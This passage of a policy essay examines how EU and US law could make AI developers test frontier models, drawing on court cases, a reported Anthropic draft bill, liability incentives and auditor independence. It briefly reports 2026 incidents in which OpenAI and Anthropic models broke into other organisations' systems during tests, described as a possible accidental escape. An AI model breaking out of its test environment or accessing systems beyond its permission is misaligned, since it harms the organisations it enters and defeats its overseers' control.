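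The EU has revised its directive on defective products, and member states must put the new rules into effect by 9 December 2026. Under these rules, software counts as a product and judges can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, judges can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant has shown that this is likely. These rules make it easier for injured people to prove their case, but they apply only after the injury.

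### When the company must prove its product safe

EU pesticide law requires the manufacturer to prove that a product is safe before it goes on sale. Officials therefore rely heavily on tests that the manufacturer supplies, an arrangement that a group of French activists brought before the EU's highest court.

In September 2016 Mathieu Blaise and 20 others went into shops in Ariège, in south-west France, and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. At their trial they argued that they had acted to protect public health. The French court asked whether EU pesticide law breached the precautionary principle by relying on studies from applicants who might be biased.

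The Court of Justice of the European Union found no such breach in *Case C-616/17* (2019), known as *Blaise*. Applicants supply the studies because they have to prove that their products meet the criteria. In the Court's view, this supports precaution, since nobody presumes a product to be harmless. But the Court also set out what officials must do with the studies:

- They cannot rely on a study unless the applicant shows that a reliable institution carried it out using accepted scientific methods.
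- If the evidence is insufficient, they must ask for more.
- They must consider evidence from other sources that might contradict the applicant, and must not always give the applicant's studies the most weight.
- If the applicant still hasn't proved its case, they must refuse permission, and they don't need a second assessment to do so.

With those duties in place, the Court saw no manifest error in the lawmakers' decision not to require an independent check of every study.

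In *Fact or Fiction?*, Paulini (2020) objects that the Court examined only whether the rules were adequate in general and ignored problems in how they had been applied. The objection is just as relevant to AI, because a duty to examine a company's tests critically protects nobody if officials lack the staff or knowledge to do it. Paulini also describes a later EU reform that lets the Commission, in exceptional cases of serious controversy, ask the food safety authority to commission its own studies. The AI Office could similarly use its power to evaluate models when a developer's results look doubtful.

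Moving the whole burden to AI developers would be harder. Requiring them to prove safety is only fair if a safe product can pass, and even a harmless model with clean results on all three packages would fail a limit of 1 in 100,000. Pesticide law helps manufacturers by listing the data they must submit. Regulators could write a similar list for AI hacking risks today, but would struggle to write one for loss of control.

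### How closely EU judges look

A developer can challenge a demand from the AI Office in court, but the judges will not redo the technical assessment. As in *Fedesa*, they generally look only for a manifest error, though they also check that the facts are accurate and the evidence is reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion.

The courts are much stricter about procedure. The leading case, *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90), concerned an electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich had imported from Japan. The university wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European company made an equivalent instrument. The Commission consulted a group of experts, decided that an equivalent existed, and refused the exemption.

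In 1991 the Court of Justice declared the refusal invalid without deciding which microscope was better. It reasoned that when officials have wide discretion, procedural guarantees become more important. Officials must examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person affected, and give adequate reasons. The Commission had done none of this properly. Nothing showed that its experts knew the relevant sciences or had asked anyone who did, the university never had a chance to explain its needs to them, and the written reasons were inadequate.

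If the AI Office demanded package C, it could probably defend its view that an uplift study reveals more than another set of questions. It would have trouble defending the demand if no reviewer understood biology, or if it had never answered the developer's offer of a €6 million study with fewer participants.

The AI Office therefore has to justify its demand, but a developer who goes to court must in practice show a serious mistake in the reasoning or the procedure. This division of work is sensible as long as the AI Office has examined the question itself. If it has merely accepted a company's own figures, and a court then defers to it, nobody independent has checked them. Judges have more freedom over fines, which the AI Act allows them to cancel, reduce or increase.

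### Proving imminent danger to a court

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would place a much heavier burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

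Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or any independent evaluator. The draft also directs the judge to consider the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, told his followers that the draft had made him "viscerally angry". He objects that it doesn't direct the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

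In the example, the possible catastrophe is easily large enough, so lawyers would argue over whether it is "imminent". A 1 in 10,000 chance spread over the model's whole time in use would hardly qualify, and the most worried expert's estimate of 1 in 100 might not either. The developer would benefit if tests were inconclusive or had never been run.

There is a serious argument for making the government go to court. In the summer of 2026, export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after what Politico described as "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives. A company in that position has good cause to want a judge who will demand reasons. But judges can do that without deciding every technical question afresh, as the Munich case shows. Congress could also set different standards for different orders. Reasonable suspicion might be enough for a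 four-week delay while the developer runs package B, and a long ban might require proof of imminent danger.

The draft would require independent evaluators to assess developers periodically and to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, would set standards for evaluators.

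Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

### Why lawsuits alone would leave testing too low

If the government rarely manages to stop a release, safety depends mostly on the threat of lawsuits, which weakens as the possible loss grows.

Suppose the developer in the example expects to lose every lawsuit but owns only €10 billion, so it can't lose more than that. Package A has a 16% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, so at the central estimate its expected saving to the developer is 1/10,000 × 16% × €10 billion = €160,000. The package costs €200,000, so a developer who thought only about damages would refuse even the cheapest tests, whether the catastrophe would cost €100 billion or €10 trillion.

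Dead people cannot sue. Their relatives often can, but many courts compensate relatives for their own losses and award little or nothing for the life that ended. A large enough catastrophe might also leave few surviving relatives and no working courts.

Testing can also produce evidence against the developer. An alarm from packages A and B is probably false, and a developer might investigate it, find nothing and release the model. If a disaster follows, the victims' lawyers will show the jury that alarm. A developer that never ran the tests has no such record and can claim it did not foresee the danger.

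American courts do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of carelessness, because otherwise owners might hesitate to make them. No equally general rule protects tests that a company ran before the accident. Lawmakers could create one, but it might deprive victims of their best evidence against a developer who ignored a clear warning. A better remedy is a regulator who can require tests and see the results whether or not anyone sues, so that a developer gains nothing by skipping the tests.

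Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages to address the limit on what a developer can pay. In the example, a developer with €10 billion could not pay the remaining €90 billion in damages from the smaller catastrophe. At the central estimate, that is an expected shortfall of €9 million. Suppose the release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident that exposes the same weakness. If courts added €900 million to the damages for that accident, the developer would face the full expected cost of its decision while it could still pay.

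However, the right amount depends on the disputed probability. It would be €9 million on the lowest estimate and €90 billion on the highest, nine times what the company owns. The method also fails if the first accident is the catastrophe.

### When a whole industry skips the test

A developer sued for skipping a safety test will probably argue that no other developer runs it. Judge Learned Hand dealt with this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In a gale off New Jersey, two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and hardly any tug owners supplied them.

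Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He wrote that a whole trade might have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must have the final say on what care is required. The point applies well to frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models and they watch one another closely. If all of them stopped at package A, it would be normal practice, but a court could still find it careless.

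Like *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the ruling is most useful against defendants who omit cheap precautions, since a suitable radio cost little by 1932. Custom can also hurt a defendant. Once most developers run package B, a developer that skips it will need a good explanation.

### The AI Office's first four months

The EU has assigned the checking to its AI Office, which is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the responsible unit when its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. If the most advanced models come from 5 to 15 companies, as the chairs of the Code assumed, that is between two and seven people per company. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

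The first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", went out on 24 August. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The European Commission's strongest powers let it require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A Commission spokesman said publicly on 11 September that it could do this "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Such commitments might suit the example model best. If the developer committed to running package B, officials could enforce that specific commitment without having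 to prove that the model was dangerous.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests for information about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting.

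By 6 December the Commission had announced no formal investigation or fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies win this argument, the AI Office will have little control over the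 dangers that tests create.

### Auditors by the end of the year

In the United States, Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models, and the White House is relying on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

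The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

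The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A developer could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model the next day and receive the audit in the spring. The controls are meant to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That description fits the summer's hacking incidents better than the case of a person seeking help with a biological weapon.

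An auditor hired by a company also has a reason to please it. In 2013 Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

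The six companies could adopt the same system by paying into a shared fund and letting an outside body choose each company's auditor. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, but often nobody can be sure whether testers got a model to show its full ability, so a lenient auditor of AI models would be harder to catch.
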